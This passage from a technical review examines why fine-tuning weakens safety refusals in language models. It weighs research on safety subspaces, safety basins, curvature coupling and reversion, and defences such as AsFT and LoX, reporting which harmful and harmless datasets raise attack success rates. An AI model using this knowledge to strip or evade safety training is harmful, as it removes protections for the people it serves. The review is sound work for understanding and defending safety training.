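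Neither general damage to the models nor excessive caution explains the two results. In the two Qwen models checked, scores on the MMLU exam stayed within about a point across all the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time gave no better separation, and the findings also held for a model safety-trained with direct preference optimisation.

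The safety weight difference might be the wrong place to look, so the researchers also compared the updates with each other. For two subspaces with perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of Q and R, they calculated

overlap = (sum of squared entries of QᵀR) / (dimension of the smaller subspace)

The result is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. This did not happen in any layer of any model, and the harmful update overlapped most with the update from mathematical training.

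Part of that overlap may arise because the harmful and mathematical updates start from the same weights and use the same training settings, while the developer's safety training started from the base model. This explanation does not cover the models that the researchers themselves trained on safe answers. In those models, the strongest overlap was between the safety and mathematical updates, even though those two started from different weights.

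The final test compared activations on mathematics problems and two collections of harmful text, using 5,000 prompts from each. If safety had its own activation subspace, activations on the two harmful collections would resemble each other more than either resembled those on mathematics. This was true in some cases but not in others.

This last test could easily miss a direction that controls refusal. If every harmful prompt gives the activation (10, 1) and every harmless one gives (10, −1), the leading directions of the two groups have an overlap of 0.96, even though the second entry separates the groups perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions in a particular model's activations that strongly affect refusals. They dispute the stronger claim that such directions form a stable subspace used only for safety, which developers could edit or protect without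 affecting anything else.

### Whether the two camps disagree

The two groups agree on the facts they both measured. Wei and colleagues found that the most important weights for refusals are also important for general ability, so deleting all of them reduced the model to guessing. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of safety training also contribute strongly to useful learning. Both groups found that protecting the supposed safety region during fine-tuning does not keep the model safe.

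The two papers reach different conclusions because they address different questions. Wei and colleagues show that some change to the weights removes refusals while sparing most other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace that contains the harmful part of a fine-tuning update but little of the useful part. Such a weight change can easily exist in a model that has no such subspace.

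A toy model with three weights shows why freezing a weight that refusal depends on may not protect refusal. Suppose the model refuses when a margin, w₁ + w₂, is positive, and its score on a useful task is w₂ + w₃. With w₁ = 8 and w₂ = −3, the margin is 5, so the model refuses. Deleting w₁ lowers the margin to −3 and leaves the task score unchanged, as in the pruning experiments. If a developer freezes w₁, harmful fine-tuning can still bring the margin to −3 by lowering w₂ by 8, and it can keep the task score the same by raising w₃ by 8. Freezing w₂ as well would prevent this, but it would also block one of the two ways to learn the task.

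The studies also chose directions differently. Wei and colleagues subtracted whatever ordinary answers needed before deleting anything, while Ponkshe and colleagues did not subtract useful directions from their candidate subspace. A search based on singular vectors could miss the 80,000 weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted, because it ranks directions by their share of the total change. A useful next experiment would be to build a subspace with Wei and colleagues' subtraction method, then test whether removing it from a contaminated update lowers harmfulness more than accuracy.

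Neither side measured the curvature of safety behaviour, and the low-rank gradients that other groups have reported on refusal examples describe only slopes.

### The safety basin

A more direct way to study the region around a safety-trained model is to change its weights and test the result. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families in random directions. They scaled each direction layer by layer, so that a step of 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its norm, and tested the models on 80 harmful requests at each of 20 points along the line.

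The models stayed as safe as before while their weights were close to the original ones, but beyond a certain distance safety collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. Its abrupt edge resembles the first-token margin example, where refusal barely changes until the margin is nearly used up. By contrast, scores on three MMLU subjects, which test general abilities, changed gradually and differently for each subject.

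Safety collapsed while Llama-2-7B-Chat could still write fluently, which it did up to a distance of about 0.4. At 0.25 in one direction along a random line, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also gave advice on creating computer viruses. At the same distance in the opposite direction, it still refused the virus request.

Fine-tuning moves a model out of the basin much sooner than random changes to the weights would suggest. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 85% on 520 requests. Plots along random directions don't show this path because they are almost perpendicular to it, so Peng and colleagues plotted the line from the original to the fine-tuned weights. Training on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together kept the model inside the basin, with an attack success rate of 0.2%.

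A rough comparison of two other experiments shows how much the direction of a weight change matters. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when every weight received random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The harmful fine-tuning by Ponkshe and colleagues took about 125 steps, with a learning rate that started near 0.00001 and declined. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the typical weight moved at most about 0.0006. Although this is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of a Qwen2.5 model of the same size from 1.30 to 2.12.

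A wide basin is not evidence against a few very sensitive directions. Suppose that only 1,000 out of 7 billion directions affect safety, all equally. A random move has about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, a random move would have to be about 2,600 times as long as a move aimed at those directions to do the same damage.

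For the same reason, the basin's width offers little protection against fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* uses the distance the weights have moved to derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. Any such bound that relies only on the average safety under random noise must allow for the worst direction, so it becomes uninformative once the weights have moved more than a few times the noise level, or about 0.01 in total. A single step that changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 has a length of about 0.8, which is far beyond that range.

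Peng and colleagues propose the average safety within a distance of 0.5 as a measure of how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After training on ten harmful examples, their attack success rates were 85% and 89%. These outcomes are so similar that comparing the two models gives the measure little support.

### Along and across the safety weight difference

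Instead of random directions, *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the safety weight difference and the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. It measured how far a model could move along each before becoming unsafe.

| Model | Along the safety weight difference | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
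| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the safety weight difference, with an average cosine of 0.0006 in Llama-2-7B. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model sits in a safety basin that is long in the direction of safety training and narrow across it.

This would contradict the claim by Springer and colleagues that safety is lost through movement *inside* the safety-sensitive subspace only if safety training had moved the weights along the directions of highest curvature. For example, if the safety loss is ½(20u² + v²), training might move the weights from (1, 10) to the minimum at (0, 0). The difference between start and end lies mostly along v, the flat direction, because the weights started farther from the minimum in v than in u. The curvature is 1.2 along this difference and 19.8 perpendicular to it, close to the maximum of 20. Moving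 the weights perpendicular to the difference therefore moves them into the safety-sensitive subspace.

On this reading, the two findings are consistent with each other and with the earlier experiments on training losses, in which lasting progress came along low-curvature directions. If lost safety grows with the square of the distance, a ratio of 13 between the tolerated distances means that the curvature is about 170 times higher along the harmful direction. This estimate is rough, because safety falls off abruptly rather than quadratically. Yang and colleagues did not compute a Fisher matrix, so it is unknown how much their harmful direction overlaps with its leading eigenvectors.

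Their description of the basin is too broad in one respect, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the safety weight difference, including the random directions that Peng and colleagues found to be safe over long distances. Only some perpendicular directions are dangerous, and harmful fine-tuning moves the weights along those. The small cosine is also unremarkable. Yang and colleagues stress that it is below the 0.0085 they measured for random directions, but two random directions in 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so 0.0085 cannot be the cosine across all the weights at once.

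The basin is also compatible with the finding that the leading directions of safety training amplify harm, even though both start from the same weight difference. If the only nonzero entry in a difference matrix is in the top left corner, Yang and colleagues' direction is that entry. Ponkshe and colleagues' subspace is the whole top row, because every change there acts through the same output. A change to the top right corner is therefore inside the subspace but perpendicular to the direction.

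Yang and colleagues turned their finding into a protection method, also called AsFT, which adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

ΔW is the fine-tuning update, C projects it onto the safety weight difference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the part of the update that lies outside the direction of that difference. The test used rank-8 LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe responses to new harmful requests.

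| Model and task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 48.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 56.0 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 73.6 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B, news topics | 49.2 | 5.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
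| Gemma-2-9B, news topics | 32.0 | 6.0 | 88.3 | 86.6 |

These are large improvements with little or no loss of accuracy, and they held for λ from 0.1 to 10. But they do not show that the safety weight difference makes the method work. With a cosine of 0.0006, less than a millionth of a harmful update's squared length lies along the difference. If C projects onto that single direction, the penalty is almost exactly λ‖ΔW‖², which discourages weight changes in every direction.

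An ablation by Yang and colleagues has the same weakness as evidence for the geometric account. When they penalised only movement along the difference, harmful scores stayed high at every λ. But very little of the update lies along the difference, so penalising that part would have little effect whatever the geometry of safety.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version for developers who have no access to the base model. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning perpendicular to them. On the news task, it lowered the average harmful score across five dataset sizes from 14.8 to 9.0, while the standard method lowered it to 3.2. So blocking known harmful directions helps, but less than restraining nearly all movement of the weights, as the standard method does. They do not report a comparison with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖², which would show whether the safety weight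 difference contributes anything beyond that restraint.

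## Why training on harmless data can weaken safety

If training on harmless data changed a model's weights in a random direction, it would probably have little effect on refusals, because a model with 7 billion weights can move in so many directions that refusals don't depend on. Suppose safety is sensitive to movement in 100 directions. On average, about one part in 70 million of a random update's squared length would lie in them. Springer and colleagues prove that, for a random update of length η in n dimensions, the expected loss of safety is η²/(2n) times the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues.

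Even a small amount of harmless data can weaken safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two models on 100 random examples from Alpaca. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. When the models first received extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, the rate started at zero, but the same 100 examples raised it to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen.

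Some of this loss of safety is general damage to the model. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of almost a third of its margin over guessing. Qwen lost only about a tenth of its margin, so its result is better evidence that safety is unusually fragile.

Fine-tuning updates are not random, of course. The theorem gives a baseline, and the puzzle is what steers real updates towards the sensitive directions.

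### How curvature can bend the path

Springer and colleagues propose that the first step of fine-tuning may well miss the safety-sensitive subspace, but that the curvature of the loss then bends the training path into it. We call this bending curvature coupling. The researchers analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps.

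Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and H its Hessian there. The weights first move at velocity −g. After a time t they have moved by about −tg, which changes the gradient by −tHg and so adds tHg to the velocity. Adding up the movement gives

change in weights = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

Now let F be the Fisher matrix on safety data and P the projection onto its d leading eigenvectors. The theory needs three conditions, which the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

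- Low-rank sensitivity: the d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient g has almost no projection onto the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the bending term does have one, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

Multiplying a move d by F^½ stretches its component along each eigenvector of F by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. The squared length of the stretched move is dᵀFd, which is twice the estimated loss of safety.

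Under these conditions, the −tg term barely enters the sensitive subspace, while the bending term enters it by at least ½γt² after stretching. Halving the square of that gives damage to safety of γ²t⁴/8. Training for twice as long would therefore do 16 times as much damage.

This can happen in a model with only two weights, u and v. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −u + 0.1uv, the safety loss is 50v², and training starts at (0, 0). The fine-tuning loss slopes only along u at first, so training initially moves exactly perpendicular to the sensitive direction v. But once u is above zero, the fine-tuning loss also has a slope of 0.1u along v, which pushes v down. After time t, u is about t and v is about −0.05t², so the safety loss is about 0.125 at t = 1, 2 at t = 2 and 10 at t = 3.

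If the gradient has a noticeable projection onto the sensitive subspace from the start, the training path doesn't need to bend to enter it, and the damage to safety grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case. It matters when interpreting the evidence because a model can lose its safety whether or not the path bends.

### Gaps in the argument

The paper states the law as λγ²t⁴, which counts the curvature of safety twice because the formal definition of γ already includes F. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴. In the two-weight example, λ is 100 and γ is 1. Making the safety loss 100 times as steep increases the damage along the path 100-fold but λγ² 10,000-fold.

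The guarantee also starts late. The lower bound on movement into the sensitive subspace is

½γt² − εt − an error of order t³

Even without the cubic error, the bound is negative until t = 2ε/γ. In the appendix, ε is also multiplied by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, which makes this time later if that eigenvalue is above 1. The bound is useful only after this time and before the cubic error dominates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a period exists.

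A more serious problem is that the quadratic formula for lost safety has its own cubic error. The weights move a distance of about t, so this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The proof subtracts the t³ term and then drops it.

This gap can change the result. If the safety cost in the example were 50(v + 0.05u²)², it would have the same curvature at the starting point and γ would still be 1, so all three conditions would hold. But along the path, v is about −0.05t² and 0.05u² is about 0.05t², so the two terms nearly cancel, and the cost at t = 2 is 0.0002 instead of 2. With a minus sign in place of the plus, it would be about four times the original cost.

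In this example the sensitive direction turns as the weights move, and the path happens to turn with it. Springer and colleagues show in their appendix that the weights still move into the subspace when the direction turns, provided γ is larger than a constant that grows with the speed of turning. This example does not meet that requirement. They describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but the conditions only make it possible, and perhaps common.

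The researchers also did not measure γ or test the fourth-power law. They call the necessary second-order analysis computationally prohibitive. The full Hessian is too large to compute, but the vector Hg can be estimated from two gradients, one taken at the starting weights and one after a tiny move along g. Dividing their difference by the size of the move gives the estimate. This should be feasible for models with 2 or 3 billion weights, like those in their experiments. To test the fourth-power law, they would also need to measure safety at many points early in training, preferably with plain gradient descent, since Adam's rescaled steps do not follow the path in the theorem.

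### Is safety curvature really low-rank?

To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues used random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers, then computed the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses. Its eigenvalues fell off sharply in every layer. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 would be zero for any model. The steep decline among the first 100 is more informative, but it should be compared with results from data unrelated to safety.

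Guo and colleagues computed Fisher matrices from 100 refusals and from 100 science questions with correct answers, before giving the model any extra safety training. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science. The five largest made up 66% and 52%. Curvature was therefore more concentrated for refusals, though by less than a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from the data, since refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, and similar texts produce similar gradients.

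Guo and colleagues then tracked the curvature during training. Their extra safety training reduced the leading eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered them further in the middle layers but raised them near the output. In the last layer's down projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output, the leading eigenvalue became 11.2 times as large. In a parallel experiment with a model trained on science questions, the same matrix's curvature on those questions rose only 1.2-fold.

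Guo and colleagues conclude that a model's later layers turn its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, and that fine-tuning makes this step fragile by sharpening it. The sharpening could also be a symptom of refusals that have already weakened. They measured curvature with the empirical Fisher matrix, which squares the gradient of the log-probability of a given refusal, and that gradient is tiny when the model is nearly certain to refuse. For a refusal that depends on one token with probability p, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)². If the log-odds of refusal fall from 5 to 3.8, p falls only from 0.993 to 0.978, but (1 − p)² becomes about 11 times as large. The same effect would also explain why curvature dropped after safety training, particularly as the 100 refusals came from the training set itself. It doesn't explain why curvature fell in the middle layers while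 it rose in the last ones, so the location of the change may still be informative.

In another experiment, the same researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations after the final layer with those of the safe model, and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. This result is weak evidence about where in the network the damage occurred, because the model computes its next-token scores directly from those activations. Swapping them would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage was.

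There is better evidence that fine-tuning leaves the ability to recognise harmful requests intact. In the fine-tuned Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Training on ten safety examples brought it to zero. In the version with only 256 extra refusals, the opening phrase was less effective, cutting the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

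### Harmfulness and the overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored the models' harmfulness from 1 to 5. Earlier researchers had picked the 100 "selected" Alpaca examples because their gradients in Llama 2 resembled those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
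| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Samsum (dialogue summaries) | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

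Training on a hundred grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K made Qwen nearly as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, although the problems contain nothing that a content filter could flag. The same problems hardly affected Llama. The financial and medical datasets, which the paper calls "seemingly benign", differ from GSM8K because their answers are deliberately bad.

The paper says that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama scored 1.10, just below the original model. Guo and colleagues also saw a drop when they used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples without extra safety training. The attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 4.5% in Qwen. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8% in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. LoRA can postpone the damage but does not reliably prevent it, and in Qwen3 1.7B it was slightly worse than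 full fine-tuning on mathematics. The Qwen3 runs also used twice the learning rate of the Llama 3.2 runs, which may account for some of the difference between the two models.

Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model to connect harmfulness with geometry. The score is dᵀFd, where d is the compressed weight change from fine-tuning and F is the Fisher matrix of the original model. In full fine-tuning, training on bad advice and openly harmful answers produced clearly higher scores than training on the harmless datasets.

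The score has several weaknesses as a test of the theory. It depends only on where the weights end up, so a straight path and a bent one to the same place would give the same score. It also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score may mean only that the weights moved a long way. Dividing by that squared length would separate the effect of direction from that of distance. Finally, calculating the score requires the weight change, so the model has to be fine-tuned first, although the researchers present the score as a way to predict harm in advance.

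The score failed in two cases. The selected Alpaca examples were very harmful to both models in full fine-tuning, but their score did not stand out from those of harmless data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness for any group of datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the intruder dimensions LoRA adds to weight matrices make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling.

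### Does the first step already point towards harm?

Curvature coupling explains the puzzle only if the fine-tuning gradient is initially nearly perpendicular to the sensitive subspace. The selected Alpaca examples cast doubt on this assumption. Earlier researchers chose them using gradients but no curvature information. In full fine-tuning, these examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples from the same dataset. For some harmless-looking data, then, the initial gradient already accounts for much of the risk.

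Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second ranking method it reached 66.7%, and in the model with 10,000 extra refusals, the examples this method ranked safest weakened safety more than random ones. Avoiding examples whose gradients initially resemble those of harmful data therefore gives limited protection. Curvature coupling would explain this, but so would any other process that takes effect after the first training step. Even the least similar Alpaca examples may also have gradients fairly similar to those of harmful data, since they all show the model following instructions.

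Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout training, not only at the start and end. They first trained copies of three models on unsafe answers from two datasets and used the resulting weight changes as "danger" directions. They obtained a safety direction by training another copy of each model on safety data with direct preference optimisation. Then they fine-tuned the three models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset, and projected the accumulating weight change onto these directions.

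In all six combinations, the projection onto the danger directions rose throughout training, while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative. Models moved further when trained on larger datasets. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B moved about 8 units along one danger direction and ended with a safety score of 3.8. With 50,000 examples, it moved about 12 units and the score fell to −0.3.

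The danger directions are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect the training method. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning both to obtain these directions and to train on the harmless data, but they obtained the safety direction differently. Any change that supervised fine-tuning produces regardless of content would therefore count as drift towards danger. This is plausible because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates overlapped more with updates from mathematics than with those from safety training. A direction obtained by supervised fine-tuning on safe answers would be a useful control.

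The directions do contain some information about harm. Wang and colleagues scored each harmless example by how much more its gradient step pointed along the danger direction than along the safety direction, then fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples from each of five levels of the ranking. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B's attack success rates from the highest level to the lowest were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rate fell with each step down the ranking in 10 of 12 such tests. Scores from Qwen3-8B also predicted which examples would weaken safety in the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions.

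These scores worked best when the researchers calculated them at weights where safety was already sensitive to small changes. When they calculated the scores at less sensitive weights, training on the top-scoring level raised the rate to only 38.4%. This fits the idea that the danger in an example's gradient changes along the path.

The timing of the damage is harder to reconcile with the fourth-power law. If the bending of the training path moved the weights along the danger directions, the drift should start slowly and accelerate. In the Qwen3-8B run on Dolly, the drift was fastest at the start, when the projection rose from 0 to 6 and the safety score slipped only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed while the score fell below 1. A falling learning rate could explain the slowdown, and the danger directions may differ from the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix. But this run shows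 that safety can fail suddenly without any acceleration in the weights, because refusal holds up until its margin is nearly gone. Springer and colleagues cite sudden failures as support for their law, but such failures are weak evidence for it if a steady drift can also produce them.

### A pull towards an earlier state

Harmless fine-tuning might also weaken safety by returning a model to its state before safety training. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), Poppi and Lukas argue that the long early phases of training have a lasting effect, and that safety training moves the model only slightly away from its earlier state. They define a reversion direction in the model's activations that points back towards that state. The change in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with this direction after a single fine-tuning update, and 0.65 by step 20.

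Every cosine they measured was above the 99th percentile for random vectors spread evenly over all directions, but this is an easy standard to beat. Activations tend to vary mainly in a few directions, and almost any change to the model would favour those. Their intervention is more convincing: when they blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after 100 steps was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss in task performance. They do not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety. Because the direction is in activation space, the result does not show whether the weights moved into a region of high curvature. Still, a cosine of 0.43 after one update means that movement along the reversion direction began immediately and did not depend on a gradual bending of the training path.

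*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the return through the model's output probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the token scores is the model's current probabilities minus those in the data. Each training step therefore makes the tokens in the training text more likely and whatever the model would otherwise have said less likely. If the model would otherwise have given a single stock refusal, the whole reduction in probability falls on that phrase.

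Let S be the probability of a safe response. In the simplest version of their theory, with a single token and a learning rate of η, one step changes S by about

η × S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force depends on whether the training data favours the tokens of safe or unsafe responses. The rebound force depends only on the model:

rebound force = −S × Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σbⱼ²

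Here aᵢ is the probability of token i given a safe response, and bⱼ is the probability of token j given an unsafe one. Suppose S is 0.9 and unsafe responses begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every refusal begins with the same token, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is only −0.08, so varied refusals should last longer.

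To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers or on Alpaca. In both cases, models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster than others with the same initial safety rate. The researchers did not measure the forces, and they describe the results as consistent with the theory. Alpaca was also less neutral than they intended, because they had used it to teach both models to follow instructions before the safety training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca therefore returned the models to data they had already learned.

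The formula above assumes that a step on any training prompt changes the scores for a harmful request as directly as it changes the scores for that prompt. The full theory multiplies each effect by a kernel, which measures how much a step on one prompt changes the scores for another. The kernel is an inner product of the two prompts' gradients with respect to the weights, so if a mathematics problem and a harmful request had perpendicular gradients, the kernel would be zero, and so would the rebound. The theory therefore explains which refusals are most easily undone, but it assumes that unrelated prompts share weight directions, so it doesn't answer the original question of why they do.

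Huang and colleagues also found that safety training still affects models after its visible effects are gone. They removed safety behavior from several models until their scores were back near the starting level, then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned faster. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' report of recovery after ten examples.

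### Two kinds of curvature

Curvature can contribute to forgetting in two ways. In the first, called curvature coupling, the fine-tuning loss curves and bends the training path. In the second, the loss for the old behaviour curves along that path, so each step harms the old behaviour more.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studied how further training on pretraining data erases a fine-tuned behaviour in Pythia-70M. It measured the curvature of the loss for that behaviour and found that the loss was especially sharp along the direction in which the later training moved the weights. The sharpness grew steadily with the share of new data in the original fine-tuning, so narrowly trained behaviour was the most vulnerable to being erased, as in the experiments with narrow refusals. The paper presents this as support for theories of curvature-driven forgetting. The result supports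 Springer and colleagues' claim that certain weight changes are especially damaging, but it does not test whether curvature steers the weights towards those changes. The experiment also used a very small model and a behaviour other than refusal.

Curvature at the starting point may not predict the damage well either. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared the second-order formula with the actual rise in pretraining loss after models were fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. The formula usually overestimated the rise. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became steadily less accurate as the rate increased. This is a problem for Springer and colleagues, who need the formula to give a minimum for the damage. For refusals, the formula may well underestimate the damage instead, since a confident refusal barely weakens under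 small weight changes but weakens sharply under larger ones. Still, the formula can't be assumed to hold at ordinary learning rates.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that two fine-tuned models could move equally far from their starting weights yet differ greatly in how much general ability they kept. Under fixed training conditions, loss on the new task and the decline in general ability moved together along one curve, which the paper calls trajectory lock-in. Many methods meant to stabilise training only changed how fast a model moved along this curve. A model could leave the curve only if its updates turned towards directions of lower curvature. The study measured broad capabilities, not refusals. If safety behaves similarly, a method that merely slows fine-tuning will appear to protect safety until the model has learned as much of the new task as it would have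 without the method. Researchers should therefore compare protection methods at equal task performance.

### Which directions are exposed

A small change to the two-weight example suggests that the directions most at risk are those where safety is sharply curved but the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat. Adding 10v² to the fine-tuning loss makes it −u + 0.1uv + 10v². The safety cost is still 50v², so its curvature is unchanged, as are the initial gradient and γ. But the fine-tuning loss now has a curvature of 20 along v, which pushes v back toward zero. Instead of accelerating, v settles at about −0.005u. At t = 2 the safety cost is about 0.005, compared with 2 in the original example.

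The original path did so much damage because the fine-tuning loss was flat along v, so nothing stopped the weights from moving in that direction. The most vulnerable directions should therefore be those in which the new task's loss is flat and safety degrades steeply, provided that an initial slope or curvature coupling pushes the weights along them. Without either, a flat direction is harmless because the weights never move along it.

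This is an inference that none of these studies measured directly. It fits the valley picture of training, in which lasting progress comes from movement along flat directions. If it is right, Adam would be riskier than plain gradient descent for the same progress along the steep directions, because Adam moves the weights much further along the flat ones. It is also a reason for caution about the lock-in study's recommendation to turn updates towards low-curvature directions. If developers measure curvature only on the new task, they could move the weights in the directions to which safety is most sensitive.

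Researchers could test the idea on a modest-sized model by computing the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix on safety data. For each eigenvector, they would measure the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and how far fine-tuning moves the weights along it. If the idea is right, most of the estimated harm to safety should come from eigenvectors along which the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat. A second test, which would take less compute, could use the relative critical sharpness of Kalra and colleagues, which needs only forward passes. Researchers would measure how far the weights can move along each fine-tuning update before the task loss rises, and how far before the loss on refusals rises. In a vulnerable model, the loss on refusals would rise after a very small move, long before the task loss does.

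## Methods that protect safety during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning weakens refusals when it moves the weights in directions to which refusals are sensitive, so most protection methods try to prevent movement in those directions. Different methods estimate the directions from the safety weight difference, the activations that harmful prompts produce, or the gradient of the loss on refusals. These estimates may differ from each other and from the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix. Developers can apply such methods before, during or after fine-tuning, and can add measures that do not depend on weight directions, such as constraining the first few tokens of a response or mixing in other data.

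### A sturdier starting point

Perin, Chen and colleagues proposed LoX, or low-rank extrapolation, in 2025. It pushes a model further the way safety training already moved it. Let D be the safety weight difference for a matrix W, and let P project onto the k leading output directions of D. LoX replaces W with

W + αPD

where α sets the distance. This takes no training. In tests on Llama-2-7B, LoX lowered the attack success rate after harmless or harmful fine-tuning by 11 to 54 percentage points, and the model could still learn new tasks. The researchers attribute the improvement to a flatter region of weight space.

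The refusal margin from the first-token example illustrates how this could work. Suppose safety training raised the margin from −3 to 5, and extrapolation raises it to 9. Fine-tuning that lowers the margin by 6 would leave the original model at −1, where it refuses 27% of the time, and the extrapolated model at 3, where it refuses 95% of the time. The extrapolated model's surroundings look flatter because its margin is farther from zero, so a small change in the margin affects the refusal rate less. But fine-tuning moves the margin as easily as before, so enough of it would still remove the refusals.

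Developers could also aim for flatness earlier, during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* studies this approach, but it measures forgetting by the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning, so it is not evidence about refusals. A model learns to refuse after pretraining and from different data, so the method would protect refusals only if the pretraining and safety losses share steep directions, or if flatness in one tends to come with flatness in the other.

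### Removing the harmful part of each step

Suppose a model has two weights. The loss on refusals has the gradient s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the fine-tuning loss has the gradient g = (2, −4). With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights by (−0.2, 0.4). The dot product of this step with s is 0.2, so the loss on refusals rises by about 0.2. To prevent this, subtract from g its projection onto s. The dot product of g and s is −2, so the result is

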